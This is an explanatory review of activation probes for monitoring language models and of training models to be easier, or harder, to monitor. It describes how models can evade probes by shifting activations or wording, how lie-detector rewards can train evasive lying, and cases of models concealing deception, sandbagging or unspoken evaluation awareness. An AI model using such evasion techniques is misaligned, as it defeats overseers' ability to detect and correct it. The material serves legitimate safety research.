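# Training models so their own internals become easier to monitor

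## How activation monitors work, and why one might train the model as well

An activation monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. It flags signs of things the model's operators want to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer that the model internally represents as false. Developers usually build the monitor after the model is finished and don't change the model. Some researchers also train the model so that its internal states are easier for the monitor to read. This might help overseers detect problems more reliably, but it might also produce a model that behaves as badly as before without triggering the monitor.

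Most monitoring today relies on text rather than activations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning. AISI's tests indicate that several of the properties this depends on are weakening. Lindsey (2026) gives an example in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a monitor that reads only text misses any steps the model doesn't write out. Lindsey takes this as a reason to speed up work on monitors that inspect activations.

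Research on reward hacking already provides some evidence that activations hold information that the text leaves out. A model reward hacks when it earns the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports that probes on open models caught cases that monitors reading the written reasoning had missed.

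### What there is to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B), and passes the vector through a stack of layers (80 in that model). Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest works on one token's vector at a time, through units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a single neuron's contribution as one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

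At a model's intermediate layers, the vector at a token may hold much information that the token itself does not, including guesses about who the user is and whether the request is a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to people, who see only lists of raw numbers.

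### Fitting a probe

The standard solution is to use labeled examples. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI used 2,610 passages that experts had labeled by hand for categories such as harassment and violence. They ran each passage through a version of GPT-4o and saved the residual stream at several evenly spaced layers. In the simplest setup, they kept only the vector at the last token. They set aside a fifth of the passages for testing and fitted a logistic regression to the rest.

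That last step is small. Call the saved vector $x$. The probe has one weight for each entry of $x$, collected in a vector $w$, and one constant $b$, and its score is

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

a number between 0 and 1. Fitting means adjusting $w$ and $b$ to make the total penalty on the training passages as small as possible, where the penalty is $-\ln s$ for a passage that has the property and $-\ln(1-s)$ for one that lacks it. A confident mistake therefore costs far more than a hesitant one. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a vector lies. There are cruder ways to find such a direction. To find the internal signal of reward hacking, Goodfire used the difference in means on simple synthetic code examples: average the activations for each of the two classes, then subtract one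 average from the other.

The operator then picks a threshold. If the probe's score exceeds it, the system might refuse the request or send it to a slower, better monitor. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes its activations to produce text. Most of the effort goes into labeling examples, and Tillman and Mossing note that the probe may need many of them.

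### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a probe gives four deceptive responses the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The deceptive response scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest response. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one, is therefore 17/20, or 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

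AUROC summarizes the ranking over all possible thresholds, but an operator has to choose one. The second common measure is therefore recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The operator decides what share of harmless examples the probe may wrongly flag, sets the threshold accordingly, and measures the share of harmful examples the probe catches. In the example, an operator who can tolerate one false alarm among the five honest responses (a rate of 20%) sets the threshold at 0.5 and catches three of the four deceptive ones, a recall of 75%. An operator who can tolerate none has to set the threshold above 0.7, and recall drops to 50%.

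Simple probes can look very good on this measure. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple data, such as responses to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested them on situations closer to the deception that worries people, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

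They still judged this not robust enough as a defense. Low base rates are one reason they might be right. If 100 requests in a million are malicious, a probe with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 95 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

### Monitors in use

Google DeepMind nevertheless runs probes in public versions of Gemini, after a good deal of engineering. Findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed those probes. The paper describes probes that read the prompts users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers followed the method above, using activations from a single middle layer. For each probe design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. They chose the threshold to minimize a weighted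 error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

The simplest design, a mean-pooled linear probe, scores every token and averages the scores, so a few malicious lines inside several hundred thousand tokens of harmless code barely change the result. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 99% of the long-context attacks. Using the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes more false alarms, because a very long harmless prompt has many chances to produce a stray high score. One such linear probe, which takes the maximum of a running average, missed under 2% of the long attacks but flagged almost 14% of the harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Also trained without long prompts, it missed 3% of the long attacks and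 wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, peak of running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

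The selected probe's error is close to that of the full language model in the bottom row, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. If the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error falls below what either achieves alone, though the error bars are wide. The selected probe still missed more than two in five disguised attacks, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each malicious request as a natural part of a longer narrative.

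Anthropic has instead built tools that translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models as a pair. The first describes an activation vector in words, the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone, and training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, monitoring for misalignment that a model never puts into words is now one of the main aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. However, the descriptions are known to include invented details. A commentator's review of the method, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), notes that the rate of verifiably false claims in them stayed roughly flat throughout training.

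### Why change the model

In all of this work, engineers improve the monitor and leave the monitored model fixed. This approach is limited because a probe can use only what the model happens to encode, at the layer and tokens the probe reads, and in a form the probe can handle.

The form in which a model represents a property matters because a linear probe uses only a single direction. Suppose a model represents two features, A and B, each along its own direction, and the property of interest holds when exactly one of them is present. The activations contain the necessary information, but no weighted sum of A and B separates the two classes, so a linear probe will fail. A more flexible probe could succeed, but it would need more labels and be more likely to overfit the training set.

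The layer a tool reads also affects what it finds. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* describes an audit of a deliberately misaligned model whose central quirk was the belief that it should act on rumored biases in its reward. A translation tool fitted two-thirds of the way through the model's layers picked up individual quirks but missed this belief, while a tool fitted at the middle layer found it.

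Tillman and Mossing's results are the most direct hint that information in a model can be made easier for a probe to read. They added a question to the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and fitted the probe to the activations that followed. The weights and the passage stayed the same, but the probes classified markedly better, especially when labels were few or the test passages differed in kind from the training ones. The question evidently led the model to compute something it otherwise left implicit, or to represent it in a form that a linear probe could detect. The drawback is that the model must process extra text for every reading. The basic motive for joint training is that, if it could make the model do the same thing without the question, readings would again need almost no extra computation.

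The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues training a finished model on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. An algorithm computes a loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at doing what the trainer wants, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The trainer can include a probe's error in that loss because the algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the probe's score.

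Many experiments use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which takes less memory and compute than training all the weights. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a correction added to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a correction of rank 16 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers instead of 67 million. Removing the correction restores the original model exactly.

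Fine-tuning a model to make its internals easier to monitor can also change what it writes, and KL divergence is the common measure of how much. If the fine-tuned model gives each possible next token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the original gives it $q(t)$, the divergence at that point in the text is $\sum_t p(t) \ln\big(p(t)/q(t)\big)$, measured in nats. It is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and about 0.02 when the original gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the fine-tuned model gives them 60% and 40%.

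### The opposing worry

Fine-tuning can lower the loss in ways the trainer did not intend. Suppose a model sometimes deceives, and it is trained with a loss that rises whenever a probe flags deception. The model can lower this loss by deceiving less, or by continuing to deceive while its activations shift away from the direction the probe measures. The loss alone does not favor the first outcome. How serious this problem is depends on the loss, in particular on whether it rewards accurate probe readings or only the absence of a flag.

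*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* makes this argument about Anthropic's translators. It argues that their readings can be trusted only while the model under study stays frozen, as it did when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair. Once the readings enter a reward, the model has an incentive to produce activations that decode as benign, whatever else they encode. The paper predicts that someone will try using the readings as a reward within a year, and recommends that anyone buying a model ask the vendor whether decoded activations have ever been used in its training.

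This argument is based on incentives, and no experiment supports it, but there is a parallel in the neighboring field of unlearning. Unlearning methods train a model to lose hazardous knowledge, and developers judge them by how far the model's accuracy drops on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of public models that had been through such training on cybersecurity material. Accuracy had dropped, but most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

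## What each training objective rewards

Trainers have used monitors in the training loop in three main ways, with similar formulas that reward quite different things. Some train the model and the monitor together to match true labels, some train the model to lower the monitor's score, and some use the monitor's output to decide which responses to reinforce.

We write $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\phi$ for the monitor's. The model turns a text $x$ into activations $h_\theta(x)$, and the monitor turns those into a score $s_\phi(h)$ between 0 and 1. The loss $L_{\text{task}}$ covers the trainer's other goals, such as predicting text well or staying close to the original model, and $\lambda$ sets how much the monitor term counts.

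### Training for detectability

Here the trainer has a true label $y$ for each text, from a source outside the model, and minimizes

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s_\phi(h_\theta(x)),\,y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic-regression penalty from the previous section and $y$ is 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use this form to catch invented names, dates and citations. A language model with web search supplies the labels, and training adjusts a linear probe together with a low-rank adapter in the layers below it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses it to keep chosen facts about the input readable, with labels computed from the text itself.

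A model cannot lower this loss by hiding the property on labeled examples, because a deceptive example that the monitor misses adds more to the loss than one it catches. But the monitor term doesn't reward the model for deceiving less. A model that lies as often as before can still score perfectly on this term if the monitor can detect every lie from its activations. Any improvement in behavior has to come from elsewhere, such as an operator who acts on the monitor's flags.

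The objective also rewards agreement with the labels, even when they are wrong. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labeling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged entities. A badly designed target also allows shortcuts. In one of Dingeto's runs, the monitor had to predict which of 512 mostly rare words had occurred in a passage. It reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a fresh probe showed that training had made nothing easier to read. Weighting the two classes equally removed that shortcut. Because a monitor and a model can adapt to each other during joint training, Dingeto measures success only with fresh probes.

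### Training against a monitor

If the trainer drops the label and penalizes the score itself, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[s_\phi(h_\theta(x))\big].$$

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) uses the simplest published objective. It trains a small language model on the ordinary loss for predicting text plus a frozen probe's estimate of toxicity.

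The two objectives push activations in opposite directions for deceptive responses and in the same direction for honest ones. For a linear probe with direction $w$, the gradient of the monitor term with respect to the activations is $(s-y)\,w$ in training for detectability and $s(1-s)\,w$ in training against the monitor. For a deceptive response ($y=1$) that the probe scores at $s=0.3$, the gradients are $-0.7w$ and $+0.21w$. Training moves activations opposite to the gradient, so training for detectability raises this response's score and training against the monitor lowers it. For an honest response ($y=0$) with the same score, the gradients are $+0.3w$ and $+0.21w$, so both objectives lower the score.

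The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest at a score of 0.5 and nearly zero at 0.99, so this penalty pushes hardest on borderline responses and hardly at all on those the probe classifies most confidently. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) avoids this with a hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1+z)$, where $z = w\cdot h + b$ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. The gradient with respect to $z$ is constant until $z$ falls to $-1$, then becomes zero. The loss is zero for all activations beyond that point, so it does not specify what a good response would look like. A second term, the KL divergence from the original model on harmless instructions, limits side effects.

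The trainer must also decide whether to keep the monitor frozen. In the refitted version, the trainer alternates between updating the model against the current probe and updating the probe on labeled examples:

$$\phi \leftarrow \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(s_\phi(h_\theta(x)),\,y)\big].$$

Refitting the probe therefore brings back true labels, but the model's own update still doesn't use them. A shift away from one direction lowers the loss permanently if the probe is frozen, but only until the next refit if it isn't. After a refit, the score can stay low if the model behaves differently or if no probe of that type can detect the property any more.

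Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, suspects that regularly refitting the probe during training would produce models whose representations are hard to probe at all, whereas after training against a frozen probe, one could probably just fit another. He says this intuition needs testing, and the first direct test went against it. Models easily evaded frozen probes, while training against refitted probes changed the models' behavior and left the property readable to fresh linear probes.

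### Using the monitor's verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Let $\pi_\theta(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$. A trainer who subtracts the monitor's score from an ordinary task reward $r$ maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a), \qquad R(a) = r(a) - \lambda s(a).$$

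Suppose for now that $R(a)$ is a fixed number for each answer. Only the probabilities then depend on the weights, and because $\nabla \ln \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers drawn from the model, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. The reward multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that the method needs the reward's value but not its derivative, and works even when the reward is discontinuous.

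Suppose the model writes four answers that all earn a task reward of 1, and the monitor scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Trainers usually subtract the group's average, here 0.55, which reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. This gives multipliers of +0.35, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.35. The update makes the wording of the first two answers more likely and the wording of the last two less likely. It does not calculate how the fourth answer could score 0.1 with the same wording.

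There is a catch when the monitor reads the model under training. The score of a given answer then depends on $\theta$ too, and $R(a)$ is no longer fixed. The general formula that Schulman and colleagues derive has a second term for this case:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\phi(h_\theta(a))\big].$$

The second term is the gradient of training against a monitor. Policy-gradient training leaves it out because it treats each sampled score as a fixed number. Activations therefore face no direct pressure because of how trainers compute the update, and that pressure would return if a trainer let gradients flow through the probe.

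Some designs compute the reward without reading the trained model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) runs its reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as that copy reads the trained model's text. A change in the trained model's activations can therefore raise the reward only if it also changes the text.

Preference learning uses even less of the probe score, which serves only to rank responses. Wehner and Fritz sample five responses per prompt and label the one with the lowest score "chosen" and the one with the highest "rejected". They then apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

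### Why indirect pressure can still teach lying

Evasion through wording remains possible in all of these designs. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, study a setting where human raters prefer lies they don't notice. An undetected lie is worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that the detector catches −1. They turn these values into preference labels with a standard formula that makes the probability of choosing an answer proportional to $e^{R}$. An undetected lie then beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected one 12% of the time. (They give the second figure as about 5%, which doesn't match the formula.)

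Training can reward lying even when the detector catches most lies, because the policy can learn to tell the kinds of lies it misses. If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, a random lie earns $2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$ on average, which beats the truth only when $p$ is below one third. Yet policies trained by reinforcement learning lied in the great majority of their answers when the detector caught somewhat under 70% of lies, a rate at which a random lie earns about zero. Once sampling turns up a style of lie that the detector misses, training reinforces that style, and each such lie earns the full 2. The detector in this experiment labeled a fixed dataset using the original model's activations, so the policies can only have evaded it through wording.

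A KL penalty can prevent this. With penalty coefficient $\beta$, the optimal model multiplies the original probability of an answer with reward $R$ by $e^{R/\beta}$, then normalizes. If an undetected lie gets 1 more reward than the truth, its probability relative to the truth grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the original model produces one such lie for every thousand truthful answers. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7 and the lie stays rare. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, and the lie outnumbers the truth by 22 to 1. Real training won't reach this optimum exactly, but the example shows why the coefficient can matter so much. It also shows that the penalty protects honesty only where the original model was honest.

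People disagree about how far evasion learned this way would spread to other monitors. Nanda finds probe-based rewards less concerning than gradients through the probe, though he grants that they could still break it. A commenter on his post guesses the reverse, that gradients through one probe will mostly break that probe, while reinforcement learning teaches a more general way of not triggering probes. The reply to this guess is that the reward models long used in training are more or less linear probes on a final layer, that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result, and that experiments are needed to find out how easily a probe breaks. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because a reward model normally reads its own activations, as in the design of Prasad and colleagues, and not those of the model it scores.

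### Readable by which reader

So far "readable" has meant readable by a particular probe. A more exact definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For that observer, an encrypted message holds as much information as the plain text, which is little help to anyone who can't break the code. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about a label $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve:

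$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f[X](Y)\big].$$

The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the improvement over predicting with no input at all:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X).$$

With two equally common classes, a predictor without input has an average penalty of at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. If the best linear probe reduces the average penalty to 0.35, the activations hold 0.34 nats of linearly usable information. If the property instead holds when exactly one of two features is present, the case from the previous section where linear probes fail, the linearly usable information is zero. A small neural network could still extract all 0.69 nats.

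Processing a signal can increase its usable information, meaning the information that an observer with limited computation can extract. Decryption does this, and so do the layers of a neural network when they turn a property that is hard to extract into a single direction. Training for detectability makes the model do more of this processing so that the monitor can do less. In classical information theory, by contrast, processing a signal can never add information about anything else. Activations are a function of the text, so an observer with unlimited computation could learn nothing more from them than from the text, and training a model to make them more informative would be pointless.

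*Conditional probing* (2021) explains that the penalty on held-out examples estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}$. A fitted probe may be worse than the best probe in its family, so on average this method underestimates usable information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the logarithmic penalty with any measure of usefulness, such as accuracy. An operator could also choose recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

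A probe can also score well by picking up an unrelated feature, such as length when the deceptive examples in a dataset happen to be longer than the honest ones. *Conditional probing* therefore compares a probe that sees only such baseline features with one that also sees the activations, and attributes the difference in performance to the activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides that gain by the largest gain the full input could provide over the baseline. For example, if the baseline explains 50% of the variation in some quantity, the full input could explain 80%, and adding the activations to the baseline explains 60%, then the activations provide 10 of the possible 30 points, or a third.

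The choice of probe family matters most when a model is trained against the probe. Xu and colleagues studied fairness methods that train a representation until an adversary cannot predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the representations hid the attribute well from the type of neural network used in training, but other types could still predict it. A low score from one family of probes is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

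### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a probe caught most deception before training and flags very little now. The model may deceive less, or it may deceive as much as before without triggering the probe (obfuscation). Ordinary training may have moved its internal encoding so that the old probe no longer fits (drift), or the activations may have lost the information. In their pure forms, these outcomes give different test results:

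| Outcome | Behavior, judged from outputs | Old probe, on fixed labeled texts | Fresh probe | Old probe after the same training without a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better behavior | Rarer | Works | Works | Works |
| Obfuscation in the activations | Continues | Fails | Works | Works |
| Obfuscation in the wording | Continues | Works, but misses the new responses | Works if fitted on the new responses | Works |
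| Drift | Continues | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Information lost | Either | Fails | Fails | Depends on the cause |

The test is circular if the judge of the model's behavior relies on the monitor. Fixed labeled texts matter because a model that has stopped deceiving produces few deceptive examples. To find out where obfuscation happens, an auditor can run the original model on the new model's responses and apply the original probe to the original model's activations. If the probe detects deception, the wording still reveals it and the new model's activations have changed. If not, the new wording is enough to evade the probe.

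Drift and obfuscation in the activations can both make a frozen probe fail, and the failure looks the same in either case. Telling them apart requires a control run with the monitor term removed, which shows whether the probe would have failed anyway. Drift alone can be severe. In Dingeto's small models, ordinary continued training reduced probe performance to near chance.

Loss of information is the hardest outcome to establish. Dingeto also trained a model's activations toward their own reconstruction from a text description. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, and he concludes that the information itself was gone. But his probes were linear, so the result shows only that linear probes could recover less of the information, and a more flexible probe might have recovered more.

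### A worked example with two axes

Several of these outcomes can occur at once, as a small example makes clear. Suppose honest and deceptive responses form two clouds of activations, with independent noise of variance 1 on each axis. The centers lie 2 apart on one axis and 1.5 apart on another. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one then has a normal distribution with variance 2, so a probe on an axis with separation $d$ has

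$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe on the wider axis reaches 0.92.

If training against this probe removes only the separation on the wider axis, the frozen probe's score falls to 0.5, but a newly trained probe uses the other axis and scores 0.86. The deception continues and is still detectable, so training has produced obfuscation.

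Training removed some of the information that probes could use. Before training, a fresh probe could have used both axes, for a combined separation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$ and an AUROC of 0.96. After training, a refitted probe reaches only 0.86, and the best available probe's recall at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 57% to 20%. An auditor who compared the refitted probe only with the weaker one used in training would miss this loss, because 0.86 is close to that probe's original 0.92.

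AUROC can also hide the opposite problem. Training could shift both clouds by 3 units against the probe's direction. The ranking of responses would not change, so the frozen probe's AUROC would stay at 0.92. But recall at the old threshold, which was set for 1% false positives, would fall from 37% to under 0.1%. Resetting the threshold would bring recall back to 37%. An audit should therefore report recall at the deployed threshold as well as AUROC.

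If the trainer refits the probe and continues, the pressure moves to the second axis. Training could then flatten that axis too, or the model could stop deceiving, and the formulas don't determine which will happen. Nanda expects training to take whichever route is easier. On his account, a monitor used in training only has to be harder to evade than the desired behavior is to learn. How strong the probe must be therefore depends on the task loss. Even a mediocre probe may be enough if honest answers earn nearly as much reward as lies, but if only lies are rewarded, the probe has to withstand every evasion training can find.

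### Information a model stores and information it uses

A probe can find information in a model's activations that doesn't affect what the model does. To check whether it does, researchers change the part of the activations that encodes the property, often by patching in values from another run, and see whether the output changes. According to Prasad and colleagues, accurate probing shows that the activations contain information about a concept, while a systematic effect on behavior supports the stronger claim that the model is using it.

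Training for detectability rewards a model for storing information in its activations, whether or not it uses that information. The facts that Dingeto trained into his models' activations were easy to read, but patching those activations barely changed the models' behavior. He warns that a model could route its computation around the part that a monitor watches. A stored copy is enough for checking a claim about the input, but a deception monitor needs more because it has to work in situations that the training labels did not cover. If the model's decision to deceive depends on one representation and the probe reads another that training added, the two may disagree in a new situation.

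The distinction should also affect what happens when a trainer penalizes the probe's score. Erasing a copy that the model doesn't use is an easy way to lower the loss because it can leave task performance almost unchanged. Removing a representation that drives the deception would change the behavior, unless the model learned to carry the same information elsewhere. An intervention test before training could therefore indicate which probes to train against, though it could not rule out that the model would later move the information.

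## Experiments that adapt the model to help a detector

Language models sometimes hallucinate court cases, dates and scientific papers. These claims are a convenient test of training for detectability because researchers can use a search engine to label them as true or false. Obeso and colleagues compared linear probes on unchanged models with probes trained together with low-rank adapters inside the model. The adapters clearly improved detection, though the reason is less clear. A small attempt to do the same for deception had mixed results.

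### Labels for invented entities

Obeso and colleagues labeled entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a probe can score it while the model is still writing. They used prompts designed to produce long, detailed answers about subjects such as famous people, landmark court cases and research topics. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, identified the entities in each answer and marked them "supported," "not supported" or "insufficient information." The last two both count as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail can be wrongly labeled a hallucination.

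A person checked 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with 84% of the labels. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In the test with planted errors, the labeling system never picked out 175 of the 904 altered entities, but it correctly labeled all the ones it did pick out.

Some errors involve no false entity, as when a sentence names a real senator and a real treaty but misstates what the senator did to the treaty. The labeling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases, but the method does not cover them reliably.

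### The probe and its adapters

The probe reads the residual stream about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The adapters sit in all the layers before it. If $s_i$ is the probe's score at token $i$ and $\ell$ is the usual logistic penalty, the probe's loss is

$$L_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(s_i, y_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{e}\ell\Big(\max_{i\in e} s_i,\; y_e\Big),$$

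where the second sum runs over labeled entities $e$. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside a labeled entity and 1 for the rest, so the probe loses little by flagging an error that the labeling system overlooked.

The second sum is there because a label often covers more text than the error does. In "born in 2002," for example, the error may be only in the final digits, yet the first sum raises the score of every token in the phrase. The second sum requires only one high score in a false entity, but low scores throughout a true one. During training, $\omega$ increases gradually from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

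The full loss is $(1-\lambda)L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}$, where $L_{\text{reg}}$ is either the ordinary text-prediction loss or the KL divergence from the original model. The main results use the text-prediction loss with $\lambda = 0.01$, which constrains the adapters only loosely. A much stronger KL penalty kept most of the gain and left the model's outputs nearly unchanged.

### How much the adapters helped

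The two main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and their probes were trained on about 25,000 labeled answers from five models. The table compares the linear probe with the adapter probe on four test sets. LongFact calls for long answers on general topics, and HealthBench calls for long answers on medical topics. TriviaQA has short factual questions, and MATH has mathematics problems, which were not in the probes' training data. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 10%.

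| Test set | 8B, AUROC | 8B, recall | 70B, AUROC | 70B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 → 0.894 | 59% → 68% | 0.867 → 0.905 | 65% → 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.856 → 0.896 | 58% → 68% | 0.873 → 0.906 | 65% → 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 → 0.965 | 76% → 91% | 0.948 → 0.983 | 86% → 95% |
| MATH | 0.845 → 0.885 | 57% → 69% | 0.864 → 0.875 | 69% → 65% |

The gain is fairly consistent except on MATH, where the adapters barely raised the 70B model's AUROC and lowered its recall. Adapters also helped on three more models from other developers, each trained on only 2,000 answers. For comparison, semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached only 0.71 on LongFact for the 70B model.

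The adapter probe is not yet a dependable monitor. If 200 of 1,000 entities in a set of answers are false, then at the LongFact rates for the 70B model, the adapter probe catches about 145 of the false ones, compared with 129 for the linear probe. Each probe also wrongly flags 80 true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the 70B model and having it decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. On a set of hard factual questions, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 28% to 50%, but reduced the share it answered from 76% to 19%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 21% to just under 10%.

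Part of the improvement might come from imitating the labeling system, since the same system labeled the long answers for both training and testing. I doubt this explains most of the improvement, because the labels for TriviaQA and MATH come from known correct answers and the adapters generally helped there too.

When Claude Opus 4 relabeled 224 of the test answers, the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. It should have fallen if the probes had learned Sonnet's labeling mistakes. However, the two models are closely related and may share some mistakes.

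### Exposed knowledge or added computation

If the model writes a false date, the adapters could help a linear probe detect the error in three ways. The model may already represent the date as doubtful, and the adapters may only make that representation easier for the probe to read. The model may instead encode the correct date without comparing it to the one it wrote, in which case the adapters add the comparison. Or the adapters may have learned from the labels what invented details tend to look like, which requires little knowledge of the facts. The adapters have plenty of room for added computation because they apply trainable corrections in nearly every layer below the probe.

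The test looks much like fact-checking, because in the main comparison the adapted model reads answers that the original model wrote earlier. Obeso and colleagues also had each of their five models read the others' answers, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own. Most of the signal therefore can't be an internal trace of making something up that only the model that wrote the answer has. It could still be knowledge that the adapters expose, because different models know many of the same facts.

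A detector can work without access to the model that wrote the text it checks. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) fitted linear probes to the activations of frozen models as they read a source passage and another model's answer. The probes predicted whether the passage supported the answer with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Asking the same frozen models directly gave only 0.418 to 0.728, so their activations contained much information that their verdicts didn't reflect. This task is easier in one respect, because the evidence is in the passage and the reading model doesn't have to recall it.

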